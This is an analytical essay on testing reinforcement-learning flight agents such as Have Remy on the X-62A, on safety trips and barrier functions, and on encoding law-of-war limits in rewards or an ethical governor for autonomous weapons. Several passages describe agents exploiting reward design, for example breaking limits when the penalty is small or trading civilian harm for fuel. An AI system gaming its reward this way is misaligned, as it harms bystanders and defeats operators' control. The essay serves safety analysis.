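The most specific account comes from Shield AI, which in 2021 bought Heron Systems, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, one of the company's engineers writes that test pilots found the agent too aggressive when closing in to use its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. The engineers built this pilot knowledge into training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately, though it gives no figures. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, Heron's agent had flown straight at its opponents, which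 the contest did not penalise.

Shield AI also lists conditions for stopping a fight, including flight below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Before live flights, it expected an agent to win more than 90 per cent of its attacking fights and die in fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. It measured smoothness and the use of g-forces separately, which most of the research papers do not do.

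The Debrief reports that Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said in a DARPA video that there were "no violations of the training rules" in the 2023 flights. Kohler adds that the safety pilots never had to use their switch in the dogfights. An agent could achieve the same record by avoiding every attack, and officials withheld how often the X-62A won, so outsiders cannot tell whether obeying the rules made it fight less well.

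### Have Remy

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project on evading simulated missiles. Aerospace America, which interviewed the participants, reports that Lockheed began with "dozens of different agents". These trained in simplified simulations whose details changed from run to run, because the engineers hoped the range of conditions would cover the real aircraft. The best performers moved on to more realistic simulators, and the team chose at least five for about half a dozen live flights that autumn. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points (separate trials within those flights) and billions of simulated missions beforehand. Neither account names the training method, though practice on that scale is consistent with reinforcement learning.

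On each live run, a pilot took off, selected an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. The run ended and the crew took over when the agent dodged the simulated missile, was hit or exceeded safety parameters. Some missiles were impossible to evade. The participants stressed that they were testing whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the aircraft, and they all agreed that it did.

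If training runs ended in the same three ways, the designers had to decide how to score a broken limit. Suppose a hit loses 10 points and a dodge loses none. If breaking a limit simply ends the run, an agent facing a missile with a 60 per cent chance of hitting loses 6 points on average by flying on and nothing by breaking the limit, so training would favour breaking it. A penalty of 5 points would still be too small, and only a penalty of at least 10 would remove the incentive against every missile. Treating a broken limit as at least as bad as a hit is right for a test, because the missile is imaginary and the aircraft is real. In combat, a pilot might choose to strain the airframe to avoid a real missile. Lockheed has not published how its training scored these endings.

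### A left turn made by banking right

Most of the manoeuvres, such as a half roll followed by a pull, were familiar to the crew, but one was not. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer aboard, recalled that the agent "decided it wanted to turn left" but "banked right and then pushed". The crew floated up out of their seats under negative g, and the turn became a dive. Wang's description of what the agent wanted is his interpretation of its movements, since observers could see only its commands and the aircraft's path.

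Simplified equations of motion make the manoeuvre less strange. They come from Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a study of a safety system flown on the same jet. From level flight, the rate of turn is proportional to N sin φ, and the rate at which the path bends up or down is proportional to N cos φ − 1. Here φ is the angle of bank, counted as positive to the right, and N is the load factor, the g-force that the crew feel. These are four possible manoeuvres, with invented angles:

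| Manoeuvre | Load factor N | Turn, N sin φ | Climb or dive, N cos φ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 60° left and pull | 2 | −1.73 (left) | 0 (level) |
| Bank 60° right and push | −1 | −0.87 (left) | −1.5 (dive) |
| Roll 120° left and pull gently | 1 | −0.87 (left) | −1.5 (dive) |
| Bank 60° right, with the push limited to 0.2 g | 0.2 | +0.17 (right) | −0.9 (dive) |

An aircraft can follow the same path by rolling 120° left and pulling gently or by banking 60° right and pushing. Pilots would choose the pull, in which the crew feel their normal weight despite being partly upside down, because the push leaves them hanging from their straps. Starting with wings level, however, the push needs only half as much roll, so it can take effect sooner. A reward that counted only the aircraft's path and the missile would therefore not favour the pull, and might slightly favour the push.

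The public accounts do not describe the reward, so the cause of the incident is not established. The reward may have omitted a penalty for negative g, which pilots avoid without being told. Or it may have penalised negative g less than a hit, in which case the agent made the trade-off its designers had specified. Training may have failed to find a better manoeuvre, or the jet may have responded differently from the simulator. The push may even have been the best way to escape.

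Lockheed could probably tell these explanations apart, because it reports that its engineers could recreate behaviour from the flights in simulation. They could start from the same position, replace the push with a left roll and a pull, and score both manoeuvres with the original reward. If the pull scored clearly higher, the agent had learned badly. If the scores were nearly equal, the reward probably penalised negative g little or not at all. Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force has reported such a test.

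Varying the simulator would not have exposed a missing reward term, because an agent that is never penalized for negative g has no reason to avoid it in any version of the simulator. Choosing the highest-scoring agents would not have exposed it either. Students sat in a simulator and watched the agents before the flights, but a simulator on the ground cannot subject its crew to sustained negative g.

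Whether the manoeuvre was a fault depends on the aircraft's purpose. A drone has no crew to keep comfortable, though its structure still has limits. But OJ Sanchez, who heads Lockheed's Skunk Works, told reporters that the aircraft had responded in a way "to keep the pilot alive and preserve the aircraft" (Defense One, 2026). A system that protects a pilot should take account of the forces on that pilot. Those forces matter in testing too, because the crew are one of the safeguards and are less ready to take over when they are floating out of their seats.

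### Blocking the push

An automatic limit on the load factor would have prevented the negative g. Singletary and colleagues tested one on the X-62A in September 2024, as part of a system that also enforced limits on altitude and position. For altitude and position, the system repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn at once, and measures how close that turn would come to any limit. It then sends the aircraft a blend of two commands:

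(1 − λ) × the pilot's command + λ × the command for the turn

Far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. λ rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the turn can still keep the aircraft within its limits. The system therefore takes control gradually from whoever is flying, unlike a safety trip, which takes it all at once. For the load factor, it simply limits commands to between 0.2 g and 4 g.

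Pilots deliberately tried to exceed the limits, and the system passed all 14 test points, although the measured load factor overshot its limits by fractions of a g. Such overshoots cannot happen in the simplified equations, so the mathematical guarantee holds more strictly for the model than for the jet. A human pilot was at the controls during the tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had paired a similar system with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation.

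If engineers had added the 0.2 g limit after an agent had learned to turn left by banking right and pushing, the aircraft could still have dived but turned slightly right, as the last row of the table shows. The agent could have corrected itself a moment later, but it would have lost time with a missile approaching. An agent trained with the limit in place would have had a reason to learn another way to turn left.

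In April 2026, the school tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits set by their users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports the test but not how often the rules had to intervene.

### What a few supervised flights can show

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, the 95 per cent upper bound. For all but very small n, it is about

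3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A hundred clean runs therefore put the bound at about 3 per cent, and 21 clean flights at about 14 per cent. For six flights, the exact figure is 39 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that.

Have Remy had no failures in about 100 test points if only the loss of the aircraft counts as a failure, but the 3 per cent bound is too optimistic for any one agent. If five agents shared the test points equally, each flew about 20, and the bound for each is about 15 per cent (14 per cent by the exact formula). Test points on the same flight also share the same weather and aircraft, so they are not fully independent.

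ACE's record is even harder to interpret. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the teams reprogrammed the agents almost daily and changed over 100,000 lines of code over the course of the flights. Fixing faults quickly was sensible, but a clean flight by one version of an agent is only indirect evidence about the next version. Strictly, the count of clean flights restarts after each change.

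Short flight programmes are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that appears in one flight in five has a 74 per cent chance of showing up in six flights, while a fault that appears in one flight in a thousand has a 0.6 per cent chance. The excessive closing speed that pilots noticed in Shield AI's agent may have been a common fault.

Simulation can provide far more runs than live flight, but only of a simulated aircraft. A billion runs without a failure would put the bound on the failure rate at three in a billion, provided that the simulator included whatever causes failures. After the first live flights, Hefron reported "some differences compared to simulation-based results", in a DARPA statement carried by I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025),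 by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A had not yet dealt with real sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The intercepts flown in April 2026 added a live infrared sensor, but 30 intercepts without a failure, for example, would still leave a bound of about 10 per cent.

Testers could learn more from the safety trips than from crashes. Suppose an agent approaches a limit once in 100 runs and the trips fail one time in 1,000. If these events are independent, the aircraft is in danger once in 100,000 runs. Testers could measure the first rate in a few hundred runs at little risk, but would probably see no crashes in that many runs. Independence is doubtful, though, because a manoeuvre that breaks a limit suddenly may also be the hardest to recover from. None of the programmes has published how often its agents set off a trip.

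A clean record with these safeguards is evidence about the agent, the trips and the crew working together. An uncrewed aircraft would have no crew on board, and another type of aircraft might have different trips. The converted F-16s that began flying with AI agents in 2026 have a switch that, according to DARPA, lets the pilot change between human and AI control. Those aircraft should at least let testers collect more runs. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. At Have Remy's pace of roughly 17 test points a flight, that would take nearly 1,800 flights, and the agent would have to stay unchanged throughout.

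## The law of war as a reward term, a limit or a separate check

The X-62A's safety trips work because instruments measure quantities such as height, speed and load. The law of war also limits what a weapon may do, but no instrument measures the things its two central rules depend on. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists a further duty, to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

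Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out all of these duties. The United States has not joined it but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding. Distinction is a flat prohibition, while proportionality is a comparison that the attacker must make for each attack. One of the precautions ranks targets by requiring the attacker to choose, from several that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least. Because the duties take such different forms, a designer can't expect one formula to express them all.

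### Civilian harm as a penalty

A weighted sum seems a natural way to express proportionality, which allows some civilian harm for a large enough gain. But it can't express distinction, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the gain, because a large enough reward could outweigh any finite penalty for such an attack.

A summed reward also weighs civilian harm against things other than military advantage, such as fuel. Suppose destroying a target earns 10 points and each unit of expected civilian harm deducts 15. The direct approach has an expected harm of 0.10. A detour would halve this to 0.05 but use fuel worth 1 point. The direct approach scores 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 and the detour scores 10 − 0.75 − 1 = 8.25, so the agent takes the direct approach, doubling the expected harm to save fuel. A commander might lawfully make the same choice, since the law requires only feasible precautions,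 but here nobody has judged whether the detour is feasible.

Rewards add up over a whole run, whereas the law applies to each attack. Suppose advantage and harm carry equal weight, and a first attack with an advantage of 2 and a harm of 3 scores −1 but allows a second attack that scores +9. The agent carries out both, because together they score +8. Whether the first is unlawful is debatable, because Britain and several other states declared on joining the treaty that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole, not only of its separate parts. Lawyers can argue about whether the two strikes form one attack, but the reward function adds their scores together in either case.

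### Limits that a machine can measure

Designers who prefer a limit have to state it as a number, but the treaty doesn't define how much harm is excessive. A cap of one expected civilian death might permit a strike on a lone sentry beside a family's house and forbid a strike on a launcher about to fire at a city. A cap on the ratio of harm to military advantage would adapt to the target, but someone would first have to score the sentry and the launcher on a common scale, which the law doesn't provide.

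US forces have at times set a figure for expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed a more senior commander's approval. That figure determined who had to decide, and a strike below it could still be disproportionate. If engineers built the same figure into a controller as its only limit, the controller would permit every strike below it.

A limit on average harm matches the law even less closely. If 99 attacks harm nobody and one kills 20 civilians, the average is 0.2 deaths per attack, which is well within a limit of 0.5.

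Distinction is easier to express as a limit. Designers could allow a controller to fire only when it estimates at least a 99 per cent chance that the target is lawful. They would again have to choose the percentage themselves, since the treaty requires only that attackers presume a person to be a civilian in case of doubt.

Diplomats have turned to limits that a machine can check. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), lists several, including limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks. A weapon can enforce the last three with a clock, a position sensor and a counter. These limits leave judgements of proportionality to the person who launches the weapon and help to keep those judgements valid. For example, if a commander expects a field to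 be empty of civilians for half an hour, a time limit can stop the weapon from attacking there two hours later, when the commander's judgement no longer applies.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a narrower limit on targets. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus may look the same throughout, so better image recognition wouldn't show that its use had changed. The restriction makes mistakes about the target less likely but doesn't ensure that a strike is proportionate, because a tank can stand next to a school.

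### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a separate check in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). When the robot's ordinary controller proposes an attack, a second program, the ethical governor, compares it with rules people have written in advance from the law of war and the mission's orders. The governor permits the attack only if at least one rule requires it and no rule forbids it. It then searches for a weapon and a firing position whose estimated civilian damage is acceptable, given the military importance people have assigned to the target. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

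Arkin's team based one simulated test on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when US forces held fire on a group of Taliban fighters in a cemetery. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack. If a learned controller had replaced Arkin's, the governor would still have blocked the attack, whether the reward for it was 10 points or 10,000.

Arkin argued that such robots could eventually break the law less often than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. A robot doesn't act out of anger or revenge, and since it doesn't have to protect itself, it can wait for better information when a frightened soldier might shoot. He cited a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.

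The argument about self-protection is strong for a robot with hand-written rules, but with reinforcement learning it depends on the reward. Many of the air-combat agents in research papers lose points when an opponent shoots them down, which gives them an incentive to shoot early, much as fear does for a soldier. A designer who wanted Arkin's patient robot would have to make the penalty for losing the robot small compared with the penalty for a wrongful attack, and rely on the governor when that failed.

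### Sharkey's objections and the replies

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who campaigned against autonomous weapons, argued that a robot could not follow the rules in a governor. Its sensors may detect a person but not whether that person is a combatant. Programmers also lack a usable definition of a civilian, since the 1977 treaty essentially defines one as anyone who is not a combatant. Even with perfect sensors, the robot would lack the understanding often needed to judge whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier trying to surrender.

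Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. Choosing the weapon that does the least damage around a given target is the easy problem, and computers can help with the calculation. Deciding whether the target justifies any civilian deaths is hard because nobody has a way to measure the target's value against those deaths.

The objection about sensors holds even when the recogniser is fairly accurate. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road and ten are military. A recogniser flags nine of the ten as military, along with 1 per cent of the 990 civilian vehicles, or about ten. More than half of the 19 flagged vehicles are civilian, but a governor with the rule "attack only vehicles recognised as military" would allow attacks on all 19. The governor could do better by accounting for how rare military vehicles are on that road, but the camera doesn't supply that information.

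Adding the governor may not reduce such mistakes much, because it may use the same recogniser as the policy. If each misclassified one civilian vehicle in 100 as military, and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about only one in 10,000. If they share a recogniser, they make the same mistakes, and the figure stays at one in 100. An independent sensor would therefore be more useful than a second program that analyses the same image.

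Arkin replied that people also misidentify targets, so it is fair to compare robots with soldiers rather than with perfection. He wanted to confine such robots to narrow missions with few civilians present, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until they could meet his standard. His point about human error is a good answer to the claim that any error rules out a machine, but it makes his case depend on a comparison with human error rates in the same missions, which the published simulations of the governor did not include.

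Arkin's design leaves Sharkey's hard problem, proportionality, to people, who assign the target's importance beforehand. The governor still needs an exchange rate between military advantage and civilian damage, as a weighted sum does. But a commander can set the figure for a particular mission and answer for it, whereas engineers may have adjusted a weight in a reward function until the agent flew well. The figure can go out of date, however. A bridge loses much of its military value once the column that the attack was meant to stop has crossed it.

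### What current rules require

The US Defense Department introduced Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and systems robust enough to minimise unintended engagements. Unintended engagements include attacks on people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use.

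The directive regulates how a weapon behaves and does not mention reward functions. If a low penalty for harming bystanders led a controller to kill them, that would count as an unintended engagement, but testers would have to find it first. Suppose one controller attacks whenever the chance of harming a protected person is below 67 per cent, and another only when it is below 10 per cent. If every test scene has a chance below 5 or above 90 per cent, the two behave identically. They differ only in scenes where the chance is between 10 and 67 per cent, so testers who know the reward function have a much better idea of which scenes to build.

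The ICRC seeks a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and restrict the rest. Its August working paper also defended a requirement that the functions for selecting and attacking targets be adequately predictable and reliable. This requirement would probably rule out a policy whose behaviour changes abruptly in unfamiliar conditions. It would not by itself rule out a badly chosen penalty, because a controller that always attacks at a 60 per cent risk of harm is predictable.

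The December 2025 draft came closer to addressing reward design. Its prohibitions and measures "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use" of these weapons, and choosing a reward function is part of design. In September 2026, the expert group adopted its final report, a non-binding text agreed among 128 states, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

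During the final talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep another safeguard, an assurance that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. The December draft mentioned real-time machine learning as one way a system might change them. A reward function chosen before launch would satisfy that clause, however bad its trade-offs, because nothing changes during the mission. According to an automatic transcript of the last day, published by the United Nations, Turkey said the paragraph permits autonomous functions within parameters authorised by a human. Turkey also insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

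National legal reviews may be a better way to examine the reward function. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". A literal reading could extend reviews to sensors and analysis software that are not themselves weapons. A learned planner that assigns targets from a distant computer might then need a review too. Reviewers could ask its developers what chance of civilian harm the reward function allows, but no provision in the published texts requires them to.

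In November, the report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the experts had met. The five-day conference ended early on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The wording was weakened overnight, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). A text proposed at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "including prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

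The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold argues that the consensus rule gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules, and that states that want a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere. His pessimism about the procedure seems justified, since any member can block agreement again in two years. The mandate also doesn't mention how developers train a weapon.

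### The strikes in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, one of them a 19-year-old student. Digital Trends, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where its software chose what to attack, most likely propane tanks. It exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that the drone failed to clear a building and had no link to a human operator.

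Investigators found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage. Ukrainian officials said the code showed which types of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack. Recognition may not have been the immediate problem, because the drone seems to have had trouble in flight on its way to the target. None of these accounts describes a function for estimating how many civilians were nearby. A drone without one cannot assess proportionality, so that judgement rests entirely with the people who chose the petrol station.

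The other case became public in June 2026 but took place about two years earlier. Ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two Russian soldiers, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said of the selected area. If that is accurate, distinction depended mostly on the choice of area, because the people who launched the drones had to know that no civilians were inside it. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. A former Ukrainian defence minister told the Times that those tests had killed no civilians.

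No published account of these attacks mentions reinforcement learning or a reward function, and no public investigation appears to have traced any weapon incident to a reward conflict. Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that machine-learning systems can exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee, but neither attack is known to be an example of this.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened, because a reward conflict would be hard to detect. A recogniser's code may list the objects it looks for, but a learned policy normally contains only the finished rule for acting, while the reward function stays with the developers. Investigators who recovered a working policy could run it in a simulator and raise the risk to civilians until it stopped attacking. That would reveal the trade-off, but they would need the training records to tell whether the designers had chosen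 it or training had gone wrong.

### Certifying a weapon that keeps learning

Most machine-learning systems stop learning before deployment, so testers can examine a fixed version, but a system that keeps learning in the field may change after its last test. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, by a researcher at a think tank in Islamabad, argues that certifying such a weapon may lose its meaning because certification applies to specified conditions at one point in time. An enemy could also use camouflage or deception to influence what the weapon learns. The article notes that the weapons in the Ukraine incidents were not adapting in this way.

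The risk from small updates accumulates when nobody tests them. If each update has a one in 1,000 chance of introducing a dangerous fault, the chance of at least one such fault after 500 updates is 39 per cent.

Learning in the field can also make the reward less accurate, because some harm may go unrecorded. A simulator can count every civilian harmed, but a real drone may leave before anyone knows whether it harmed civilians, or destroy itself in the attack. Suppose a hit earns 10 points, harm to a protected person deducts 15, and the system that collects the results records only one such harm in five. The average deduction for a harmful attack falls to 3 points, so an attack that is certain to harm a protected person still appears to be worth 7. The policy would grow more reckless with experience, even if nobody changed the reward function and no enemy interfered.

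A system that learns could still be certified, because it can collect data without immediately changing its behaviour. Engineers can train a new version on the data, test it and install it only if it passes. The 2023 directive requires new testing when a system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration goes further with medical devices, since it can approve a plan for future software changes in advance, including how the manufacturer will test them. Such a plan might work for a drone that learns to fly in stronger winds, because engineers can measure the results.

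Regulators could also certify a fixed check and let the policy inside it keep learning, much as the X-62A's safety trips allowed pilots to fly with unproven agents. Arkin proposed a compatible form of adaptation. If an attack does more damage than predicted, his system withdraws permission to use some of its weapons for the rest of the mission and cannot restore it by itself. Such restrictions never allow an attack that the original version would have forbidden, although they could leave a defensive weapon unable to protect anyone.

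The argument for a fixed check is convincing for limits on altitude, area, time and the number of attacks. It doesn't extend to proportionality, because nobody has a measurable limit to build into the check. For a weapon operating near civilians, the safer course is to freeze the policy before each mission and test every new version, even though an enemy may adapt faster than the testers can work.
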